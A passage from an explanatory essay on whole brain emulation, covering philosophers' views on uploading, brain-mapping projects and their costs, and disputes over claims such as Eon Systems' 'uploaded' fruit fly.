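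Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. The difference matters in practice because Hayworth's foundation has in mind scanning a preserved brain, which is not gradual.

Most philosophers with a view are more pessimistic about uploading than Chalmers. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked about a brain "replaced by digital emulation". Of the 1,017 philosophers counted, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, 27 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18 per cent gave another answer. When the survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, 40 per cent favoured death and 35 per cent survival. Since both cases involve a copy, the greater pessimism about uploading probably reflects doubts about digital minds as well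 as about copying.

The figures are limited because the question didn't say whether the replacement was sudden or gradual, which is the distinction that matters most to Chalmers, and because only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Answers also follow from a person's general theory of identity. In an earlier survey, from 2009, philosophers who thought that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time judged the teletransporter survivable by 67 per cent to 22. Those who thought that a person is a biological organism judged it not survivable by 70 per cent to 12.

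### What experiments could settle

The premises about scale, measurement and computation are empirical. The premise about scale would be in serious doubt if a worm model that included the neuropeptides still failed after thousands of hours of careful recording, or if small molecular changes, no larger than the brain's normal noise, were found to regularly alter behaviour. Correctly reading a memory from a preserved brain would be the best support so far for the premise about measurement. The evidence on all three is currently thin, and neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 disagreed about the scale at which the brain stores memories.

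Experiments can only partly settle whether an upload is conscious. Researchers can test rival theories of consciousness on human volunteers, who can report what they see, and then apply the best-supported theory to machines. The upload's own testimony would prove little, because people who think it would be conscious and people who think it wouldn't both expect it to say that it is. Personal identity is even harder to test, because an upload of Dave will insist that he is Dave whether or not Dave died.

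To dismiss uploading outright, a scientist has to know that at least one premise is false. Miller and Jasanoff don't claim to know that, and Koch's theory allows for uploading on other hardware. Nicolelis does claim to know it, but he has yet to identify the uncomputable process his case requires. Seth's position would rule out a conscious upload on any computer, but not a working emulation that behaved like the original, which would be one of the most important machines ever built.

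Confidence in the argument is just as hard to justify, because the probabilities of its premises multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about 33 per cent. At 40 per cent each, the total falls to about one per cent, even though the person has not ruled out any premise.

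## Brain mapping and brain simulation projects

Most of the data that a brain emulation would need comes from scientists who are not trying to build one. Governments and charities fund maps of fly and mouse brains to learn how circuits produce behaviour and what goes wrong in disease. The main exception was the European Union's Human Brain Project, which initially promised to simulate a human brain within ten years. It ended with a brain atlas, a collection of software and a clinical trial in epilepsy.

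### Henry Markram's promise

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had already started the smaller Blue Brain Project in 2005. Its researchers collected measurements from the scientific literature, such as the shapes and electrical behaviour of different cells, rather than scanning one animal and copying what they saw. They wrote software that grew artificial neurons to match these measurements. Other programs then calculated how the neurons would connect and added the synapses.

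The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says that the project's models capture average information about mouse tissue and are not exact copies of a specific brain. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, even a perfect version would be a species-generic emulation, meaning that it would work like a mouse brain but would not match the brain of any mouse that ever lived. This method therefore could not preserve a particular person.

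The Blue Brain Project closed in 2024. Its staff considered the mission accomplished because they could reconstruct brain tissue semi-automatically, with detailed models for most of the mouse brain and simpler ones for the parts biologists know less about. They did not claim to have a virtual mouse that behaved like a real one.

Markram made a medical case for his much larger scheme, the Human Brain Project. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* recounts his argument that mental disorders affect two billion people and that the drugs for them are largely empirical, meaning doctors use them because they seem to work. In 2013 the EU chose the project and another on graphene as two long-term programmes meant to boost European industry. The Human Brain Project's promised budget was €1 billion, and Markram said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain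 at the level of cells within a decade.

Many neuroscientists thought this was far-fetched. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a history that first appeared in *Nature* in 2023, quotes Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the project. He doubted that it would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

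The 2014 revolt against the Human Brain Project began after Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains produce abilities such as memory and attention. Eighteen laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed an open letter urging the European Commission to reconsider the project's purpose before the second round of funding. They complained that it was badly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. Markram concluded that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite behind a single vision. An independent committee said the project should state its goals more clearly and bring back cognitive neuroscience, and in February 2015 the board of directors voted to disband the executive committee.

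The project then ran for another eight years, with further changes of management. It received €607 million in total, including €406 million from the EU. Its scientists produced three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and identified six areas of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. They also mapped a part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille combines scans of individual patients with a mathematical model of the brain, and is testing in 11 French hospitals whether the results help surgeons find where seizures begin. Jirsa calls these models digital twins, but nobody expects them to contain the patient's memories.

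Participants still disagree about whether this was good value. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told *Nature* that he saw "bits of the brain" but no brain. Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, thought that ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough. An independent expert review in 2024 was more favourable. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* lists the achievements it praised, including brain atlases, simulation platforms and personalised medicine, and Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024) quotes its praise for the work on diagnosing brain disorders. EBRAINS, a shared set of tools and data, is the project's own successor, so it had reason to publicise the praise. But the reviewers and the critics were mostly judging different things. The project did respectably as a provider of tools and maps, but it failed to simulate a human brain, and by the end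 it was no longer organised around that goal.

### One particular fly

Connectomics begins with a real brain instead of an average one. A laboratory fixes the brain with chemicals and cuts it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph the sections, and software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. People then check the result for places where the software has merged two cells or split one. This step, called proofreading, accounts for most of the cost.

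The neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of an adult female fruit fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The FlyWire Consortium, co-led by Sebastian Seung, used them to produce a complete map of the brain, which was published in October 2024 and contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

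In September 2026 another team published a map of a male fly's brain that also includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. Seven electron microscopes took the images over a year. About 95 per cent of the cells in the brain are common to both sexes, and the rest may explain why males court and females lay eggs. Greg Jefferis, a senior author, hopes that studying how genes alter a fly's wiring will eventually help explain autism and schizophrenia. The map would also be useful for brain emulation because it traces circuits from the eyes to the legs.

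Philip Shiu, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. They treated every neuron as a simple unit that adds up the signals from other neurons and fires when the total is high enough. The map supplied the strength of each connection, and each neuron's transmitter chemical determined whether its signals excited or inhibited the next cell.

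The researchers then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and tracked how the activity spread. The firing rates and rhythms were reasonably close to those recorded in real flies, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The model also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding, and experiments on living flies supported the predictions. When the team stimulated the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons, activity reached the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

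These results are impressive for such a crude model, and they suggest that wiring explains a lot about short routes from a sense organ to a muscle. But the model had no body, hormones or neuromodulators, and its connections never changed, so it could not learn. Its neurons were silent until somebody stimulated them, and although it could respond to sugar, it could not be hungry. Eon Systems later connected this model to a virtual body and presented it as an uploaded fly.

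### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A map of a fly's brain shows which neurons connect, but not what they were doing while the fly was alive. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) collected both kinds of data from one mouse. Its main funder was IARPA, an agency that pays for research useful to American intelligence services.

Lab Manager reports that scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched films and YouTube clips. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the tissue into about 28,000 layers and imaged them, and Seung's team at Princeton used artificial intelligence to trace the cells. The results, published in April 2025, cover about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* explains that researchers could combine the recorded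 activity with the wiring map to work out what happened where from moment to moment.

The map covers a cubic millimetre, only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and it still needs correcting. Princeton University (2025) said that people had proofread "a major portion" of it, while Zanichelli and colleagues wrote later that year that work was continuing on a small fraction of the neurons.

David Markowitz, who managed the programme at IARPA, compared MICrONS to the Human Genome Project and described its purpose as understanding intelligence. Seung had written seriously about uploading in 2012, but in the *New York Times* article by Zimmer (2025) he gave a medical reason for the work. He said that psychiatric drugs spread through the whole brain, although doctors would prefer to act on a single type of cell. He thought the mouse data might help researchers find more precise treatments.

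Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told Zimmer that some of the barriers to mapping a whole mouse brain were starting to fall. He was much less hopeful about mapping the human brain, which is about a thousand times larger, saying, "We are not going there anytime soon."

Researchers at Harvard have mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) reports that the sample, the size of a poppy seed, contained 57,000 cells, 150 million synapses and some structures that nobody had seen before. When Zanichelli and colleagues were writing, people had fully proofread 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

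### The price of a whole mouse

In 2023, the medical charity Wellcome estimated that the imaging for a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Proofreading would cost a further $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

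A newer estimate is about a hundred times lower. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, argues that a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million. He attributes the difference to three techniques.

Expansion microscopy is one brain mapping technique. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, which can now stretch a brain to twenty times its normal size and pull its tiny structures apart. Light microscopes can then show details that used to require electron microscopes, which are much more expensive.

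Another technique gives neurons coloured labels. E11 Bio, a non-profit, makes each neuron produce its own random mixture of proteins, which show up as colours under the microscope. If a thin fibre disappears in one image and a fibre with the same mixture appears in the next, software can join them without human help. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a version with 18 proteins, each of which is present or absent, giving 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible labels. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and giving each one a different label would take at least 27 proteins. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the software mostly has to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours.

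The third is better tracing software. Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, can process about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take roughly 6.5 million hours. If these are hours of human checking, they amount to about 3,300 working years, one thirtieth of Wellcome's figure. The wages alone could still easily exceed $100 million.

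Payne, who works at E11 Bio, breaks the older estimate into steps and says how much he expects to save on each. Readers can use his figures to check whether $100 million is plausible.

| Step | Estimate using electron microscopes | Expected saving | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | Tenfold | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing the images | About $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
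| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Nearly all of it | At most about $70 million, if the total is to be $100 million |

Imaging and tracing could therefore use up the entire $100 million if the savings are at the low end. If they are at the high end, about $70 million would remain for proofreading, or one per cent of Wellcome's lower figure. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the software can work with hardly any human help. Payne also notes that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so computers would have to compress the data as it came off the microscopes.

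We can also judge the claim by the cost per neuron, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate fell from $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that cost, mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons would take $7 billion, which matches the lower end of Wellcome's range. To map a mouse brain for $100 million, the cost would have to fall to about $1.40 per neuron, even though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

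A large fall in cost is still likely. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the latest software already cuts proofreading costs to about the level of imaging costs for cubic-millimetre samples. If this held for a whole mouse brain, mapping it would cost closer to $1 billion than to $10 billion, even with electron microscopes. The further drop to $100 million is a forecast by people who are developing the technology or hoping to use it. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* shows scattered neurons traced through 10 million cubic microns of mouse hippocampus, and a whole mouse brain is about 44,000 times larger. Payne planned to increase the volume roughly tenfold every year, which would mean finishing a mouse brain around the end of 2029.

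### What emulation researchers are missing

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* was the first survey of the field on this scale since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Its five authors come from ordinary neuroscience and from the small community that wants to emulate brains. Schons, one of the five, wrote a beginner's guide to the report that introduces Niccolò Zanichelli as a computational biologist, Isaak Freeman as a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, and Anton Arkhipov as the leader of mouse brain modelling at the Allen Institute. The fifth author, Shiu, built the fly model and owns shares in Eon Systems.

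*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation and adds a minimum standard for an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring down to the synapse and a variety of cell types, and it must run at the speed at which neurons fire. A model can meet this standard and still be a poor copy, since the report treats accuracy as a separate question. In his own essay, Schons asks for more, including hormones and connections that change with experience, and he says no existing model has everything on his list.

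Brain mapping and simulation projects have mainly found that modellers are short of data. Computers can already simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. A group at Fudan University in China did this in 2024 on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so it must have taken about ten hours. But nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so the researchers guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's head, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

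Many laboratories could obtain the computing power needed to simulate a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, about as much as four to seven of the best graphics processors have. Moving data quickly between the processors is harder than doing the calculations.

Recording a living brain is harder still. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, about half of a worm's neurons and roughly one per cent of a mouse's. Most are too slow to detect individual spikes, and they last for minutes or hours. Data sets with both the wiring and the activity of the same animal, as in MICrONS, are extremely rare. Even these may not be enough, because many models can fit the same recording. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

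Zanichelli and colleagues want to finish studying small animals first. If researchers recorded what neurons do and also mapped their shapes, connections and molecules in the same worms, flies and fish, they could learn to predict a neuron's activity from these features. They could then apply those rules to a mouse or a person, whose neurons they could map but never record in full. If the rules did not carry over from flies to mammals, even a perfect human connectome would not yield an emulation.

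Perhaps fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so the plan relies on laboratories with other aims. Its supporters also have different reasons for wanting it. Clinicians might test treatments on a model before trying them on patients. Schons came to the subject hoping that copying human thought would make advanced AI safer, but he has become less sure of this because AI is developing so quickly.

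In May 2026 the Allen Institute published an article describing human brain emulation as a viable long-term goal, probably a few decades away. It estimated that complete emulations of a fly and a zebrafish would take three to eight years. The article says scientists now believe human emulation will eventually happen, but it cites no survey, and the two scientists it quotes both worked on the emulation report. Still, it shows that a large and respected institute is now willing to treat the idea as a serious goal in public. Collman, from the same institute, is pessimistic about mapping a human brain soon, but the two views are compatible if "soon" means less than a few decades.

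### Who pays for the maps

The largest public effort towards a mouse connectome is BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health. NINDS, the institute for neurological disorders, announced the first 11 grants in 2023, with a projected total of $150 million over five years. One of the stated aims is better treatment of brain disorders. The American government has already committed more to learning how to make a mouse connectome than the $100 million that one might cost.

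In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the programme's grants as part of its wider dispute with Harvard. The teams had planned to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the volume of MICrONS, to show that mapping a whole mouse brain was possible. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the grants had provided more than $4 million and that Harvard offered temporary help. A separate grant to the Allen Institute for a pipeline that could image a whole mouse brain runs until August 2028, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*.

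The US Department of Health and Human Services (2026) posted a funding call in May for technology that could produce wiring diagrams of entire brains. NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* lists deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, and says the programme should last ten years. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a publicly funded project meant to progress from small vertebrates to the mouse. The project's scientists justify it with questions about memory, disease and whether AI could learn from brains.

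Funders have also put large sums into using existing brain maps. BioCentury's *Allen Institute launches atlas-to-therapy push in neurodegeneration* (2026) reports that the institute launched a $400 million programme in June 2026 to turn its atlases of human brain cells into treatments for neurodegenerative diseases. The programme's budget is four times the hoped-for price of a mouse connectome.

Bock, whose images made the fly map possible, also advised on the emulation report. In September 2026 his university and the University of California San Diego won $19 million from the National Science Foundation for a shared imaging centre. According to The Transmitter, he doesn't want another "Mount Everest", such as a bigger brain. He would rather run many small projects for biologists who don't have such microscopes. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026)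 describes two of the first four projects. One compares eye cells across species, including sharks that hunt in murky water, and the other examines single-celled organisms, which have no neurons.

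## Where neuroscientists draw the line

Neuroscientists can spend their careers mapping brains without saying whether uploading belongs to science. The question is harder to avoid when someone offers to preserve paying customers or announces that an animal now lives inside a computer. Some scientists then say publicly that the people involved are not doing science.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary-work. He meant that scientists credit science with selected characteristics so that the public can tell it apart from a rival activity. Philosophers had long looked for a single test to separate science from non-science, such as whether observations could refute a theory. Gieryn, a sociologist, was more interested in how people separate them without one. For example, the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not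 psychics, and journal editors reject papers as unscientific.

He expected boundary-work when scientists want to take over ground that another profession claims, stop rivals from sharing their authority and money, or protect their independence by blaming outsiders for the consequences of scientific work. One of his examples is from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe and his fellow phrenologists claimed to read people's mental faculties from the bumps on their skulls. The city's anatomists refused to accept this as science. The university turned Combe down for its chair of logic, and he failed to get a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The anatomists would have lost standing if he had succeeded, particularly because he thought ordinary people could judge scientific claims as well as experts. Physiologists adopted some of phrenology's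 ideas but still did not accept Combe as a scientist.

People who gain from excluding a claim may still be right to exclude it, as with phrenology, and Gieryn did not accuse the scientists he studied of bad faith. It helps to ask whether the critics can name evidence that would change their minds.

### Freezing the dead

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Its supporters need to know how to cool tissue without destroying it, which is what cryobiologists study. But in September 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a rule that let its governors, by a two-thirds vote, turn away or expel anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". The governors had to give a member at least fourteen days' written notice of the grounds, and the member could petition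 them before the vote. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) reproduces the rule and this procedure.

The fullest history of the rule is *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991), written by an opponent. Darwin describes himself as one of the "generals" on the cryonicists' side and warns readers about his prejudices. Some of his stories depend on unnamed informants, but he also quotes letters and minutes by the Society's own officers, which are harder to dismiss.

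Cryobiologists and cryonicists had been on friendlier terms in the 1960s. Arthur Rowe gave cryonicists practical advice over the telephone during a freezing in 1968, according to the man who called him. Rowe later liked to say that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow. John Baust, a future president of the Society for Cryobiology, accepted research money from two Texas millionaires who supported cryonics. By about 1970, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on a cryonics advisory council to resign.

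One of Darwin's informants traced the formal break to a meeting in St. Louis in June 1981. A session chairman invited Darwin to show his slides of how cryonicists prepare a body, and about 15 people watched. Rumours then spread that the slides had shown severed heads, and the Society's officers worried about how a reporter would have described it. That September the president, Harold Meryman, circulated a draft policy which said selling such freezing "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist who belonged to the Society, argued that it was too early to judge. His protest led to a postal ballot, in which members approved the new bylaws by an overwhelming majority.

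The cryobiologists had good reasons for doubt. Nobody could freeze and revive a whole mammal, and a body starts to deteriorate before anyone can cool it. But some of them claimed far more. In 1980 Maxim Persidsky wrote to California's funeral regulators that no future scientific achievement could revive frozen people, partly because enzymes would digest their cells very soon after death. Darwin cites a 1972 experiment on poisoned liver cells in which most of the sacs holding those enzymes were still intact four hours later.

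The Society's treatment of two research abstracts in 1985 fits Gieryn's account best. The abstracts described experiments in which cryonicists had replaced dogs' blood and cooled the animals deeply. The work was not about cryonics, and the Society's president and treasurer both defended it. The researchers agreed to leave out their affiliations and funding source. The board still voted ten to none, with one abstention, to keep the abstracts out of the Society's journal because publishing them "would be detrimental to the Society". The board was not objecting to the data, so better data could not have changed its decision.

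Peter Mazur, one of the directors, explained the worry to the Society's lawyer the following year. He thought that cryonics had no scientific validity and disliked that its practitioners charged for it. He also feared that any association with them would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. In a 1978 letter, Meryman called the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing", so he would presumably have opposed cryonics even if it worked.

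In December 2017 the Society removed the rule that threatened to expel members who practised cryonics, and the next year it published a milder position statement. The statement treats what happens to a person's body as a private choice, but it describes preserving a body in the hope of revival as "an act of speculation or hope, not science". It also says that reviving a whole mammal would require knowledge nobody has yet.

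Cryonicists also draw a boundary between science and non-science. The *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics* calls cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor", and its introduction points out that the signatories include scientists from MIT, Harvard and NASA. Combe sought the authority of science for phrenology in much the same way.

### Nectome and MIT

The start-up Nectome brought the dispute closer to uploading. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, pioneered the aldehyde fixation method that won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes for small and large mammal brains. The article calls the approach "cryonics for uploaders". Customers would hope that somebody could eventually scan the fixed brain and run it on a computer, rather than thaw them and restart their hearts.

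At first Nectome had respectable scientific backing. The US National Institute of Mental Health gave it a small-business grant, and Ed Boyden's group at MIT joined as a subcontractor. The researchers wanted to combine Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy to get better images of circuits in the mouse brain.

In March 2018 Nectome revealed that it hoped to preserve terminally ill people by pumping fixative through their blood vessels while they were alive and under anaesthetic, which would kill them. The company thought that California's law on assisted dying might permit this. Within weeks MIT announced that it would end its subcontract with Nectome because of the scientific premises behind the company's commercial plans and some of its public statements. MIT added that neuroscientists did not know whether any method could preserve all the molecules involved in memory, or whether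 anyone could recreate a person's consciousness.

The chemistry was the same in April as in February, and still useful for studying mice. MIT objected to what Nectome proposed to sell. The university had a reputation to protect, and leaving the project put some distance between its research and the deaths of Nectome's future clients, much as Gieryn would have predicted. But MIT's scientific point was correct and remains so, because neuroscientists still disagree about which molecules matter.

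Nectome continued its work and in 2026 released a preprint on preserving pig brains. Experiments on pigs can show how well a large brain keeps its structure, but they do not settle MIT's doubts about memory.

### Eon's fruit fly

The loudest argument so far about what counts as uploading was over a virtual fruit fly. In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of the fly looking for food. Human Progress published a description of the demonstration as "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". On 8 March Eon's chief executive went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling the result "a real uploaded animal" and scoring it at 91 per cent for "behavior accuracy".

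The virtual fly used the simple brain model that Philip Shiu and his colleagues had built from the fly's wiring in 2024, and Andregg was impressed by how much the model could do. He admitted that nobody had scanned the fly's body and that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories. He promised to give it a rich environment in case it had experiences. Like Moravec, he saw uploading as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines.

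Two days later the company published a technical account. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the system is a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world and activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
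3. Software reads a few of the model's output neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from a fly's brain towards its body. It converts their activity into simple instructions.
4. The virtual body moves for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

The third step determines how much of the simulated fly's behavior can be credited to the brain model. Eon took the body from NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints, and used controllers already trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

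| Behaviour | Signal from the brain model | What the body software did |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | Activity in a descending neuron called oDN1 | Coordinated all six legs |
| Turning | Activity in the neurons DNa01 and DNa02 | Steered the walking fly |
| Grooming | Activity in the antennal descending neurons | Moved the forelegs over the antennae |
| Feeding | Activity in a mouthpart motor neuron, MN9 | Carried out the feeding movement |

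Eon Systems compared this to driving a car. Someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but in making it Eon concedes that it left out much of what controls a fly's movement. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord turn their commands into leg movements. Eon read only a handful of the descending neurons and did not include the nerve cord.

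The company also acknowledged that its engineers had chosen by hand how strongly a neuron's activity should affect, say, turning speed. It described the activity in the visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'", because it had little influence on what the fly did. It also said its results did not prove that structure alone could reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

So the brain model chose between a few actions and the body software performed them. Choosing was not trivial, but Shiu's model had already done it for grooming and feeding in 2024, without a body. The new part was the connection between the brain model and the body software. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the code for that connection.

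Scientists who spoke to The Verge for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) were unimpressed. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, complained that even the technical account did not explain the 91 per cent figure, and added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because it had the connections but lacked details such as transmitters and the strength of each connection. This was a little harsh, since the model did include predicted transmitters and estimated strengths, although it used them very crudely.

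### Supporters of uploading object

Some of the fiercest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had advised Eon privately, said the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to declare that it had uploaded a fly "unless you had damn good evidence". He then asked for the publication containing that evidence. Mindplex reports that the economist Robin Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap and also advises Eon, was more cheerful and looked forward to finding out what would and wouldn't work.

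Hayworth followed this with a statement as both a member of the fly research community and an advocate of preserving brains for uploading. He expected that someone would one day truthfully announce an uploaded fly, after years or decades of measuring how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. He accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" and of attracting naive investors with the hope of human uploads, which he thought were many decades away, and perhaps centuries.

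The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes whole brain emulation, raised more technical objections. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* mainly argues that the virtual body could hide the brain model's mistakes. A controller that can already make the body walk will turn a badly timed signal into a tidy step. The setting was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. A viewer therefore could not tell whether the brain model had made a decision.

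The foundation also said it would test whether an emulation matches what happens inside a real brain as a fly finds food, while an engineer judges a robot by whether it reaches the food. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as an internal compass, so a faithful copy should have the same compass activity. An upload should also carry the memories of one individual fly. Eon had not reported passing either test.

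Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge put the criticisms to him. He said that uploading has "different levels" and compared the fly to a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. He also thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense.

He has a point about levels, since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes a scale of them, but Eon's fly would rank low on it. It had too few behaviours to count as a species-generic emulation, and it may not even have reached functional emulation, the level below, because its brain model was inactive without stimulation. Preserving Hope pointed out that if this was a partial upload, then so were Shiu's original model and every other brain model that uses anatomical wiring.

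It is also hard to say which fly Eon had uploaded. The wiring came from one animal and the body from a scan of another. The visual system was an artificial network that researchers had trained on a task. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, told The Verge that nobody should ever speak of an "uploaded animal", because even a perfect brain emulation would leave out the rest of the animal.

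Advocates of brain emulation had more to lose than Eon's other critics. The Carboncopies Foundation wrote that brain emulation had only recently stopped being treated as "scoffed-at science fiction", and that one company's fundraising could ruin decades of work to make the field credible. It compared the announcement to the 1989 press conference on cold fusion, which left a lasting stigma. Preserving Hope worried that investors would back whoever made the boldest claims. It had some sympathy for Eon, though, because the headline reached millions of people, while a careful blog post would have reached a few hundred neuroscientists.

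This is boundary-work of Gieryn's second kind, in which members of a profession push out a rival from within. But the advocates drew their line in an unusual place. The Society for Cryobiology had excluded everybody who hoped to revive the dead, whereas Hayworth and the Carboncopies Foundation treated uploading itself as part of science and rejected a claim to have already done it. They also said what would change their minds, which the Society's board did not do when it rejected the dog experiments. Their stake in the field's reputation explains their anger, but it doesn't weaken their argument, which anybody can check against Eon's own technical account.

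### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to Eon by building a deliberately absurd digital animal. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had proposed a collaboration to her and her colleague John Tuthill the year before, but they never worked together. Her team began its own project in December 2025. When Eon's video appeared, she added the result to a conference talk and worked on the preprint.

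In *The digital sphinx*, researchers connected a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. They kept the worm's wiring fixed and linked it to the body through artificial neural networks that could learn. These networks translated the fly's sensations into signals for the worm's neurons, and the worm's output into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers trained the networks by deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program makes many attempts and earns a reward for the better ones, and the fly eventually walked.

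A worm has no legs, so its wiring almost certainly doesn't contain instructions for walking on six. The trained networks must have supplied most of the ability to walk. Realistic walking in a virtual fly is therefore no evidence that the brain model attached to it is accurate.

The preprint's reviewers at the journal *eLife* thought that Brunton's team was right to challenge Eon, but they also found faults in *The digital sphinx*. The team had written that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, and one reviewer said they should have tested this. Another pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically and flies walk rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have contributed something. Brunton's team knew from the start that its model was nonsense. Most awkwardly for the team, a reviewer asked whether it could have told from the results if a model with a fly's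 brain in place of the worm's meant anything.

It isn't certain how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts together, but Eon says it trained the controllers by imitation and set the connections by hand. If Eon's version is right, its brain model had a more meaningful role than the worm's, because the engineers chose output neurons with known functions in living flies.

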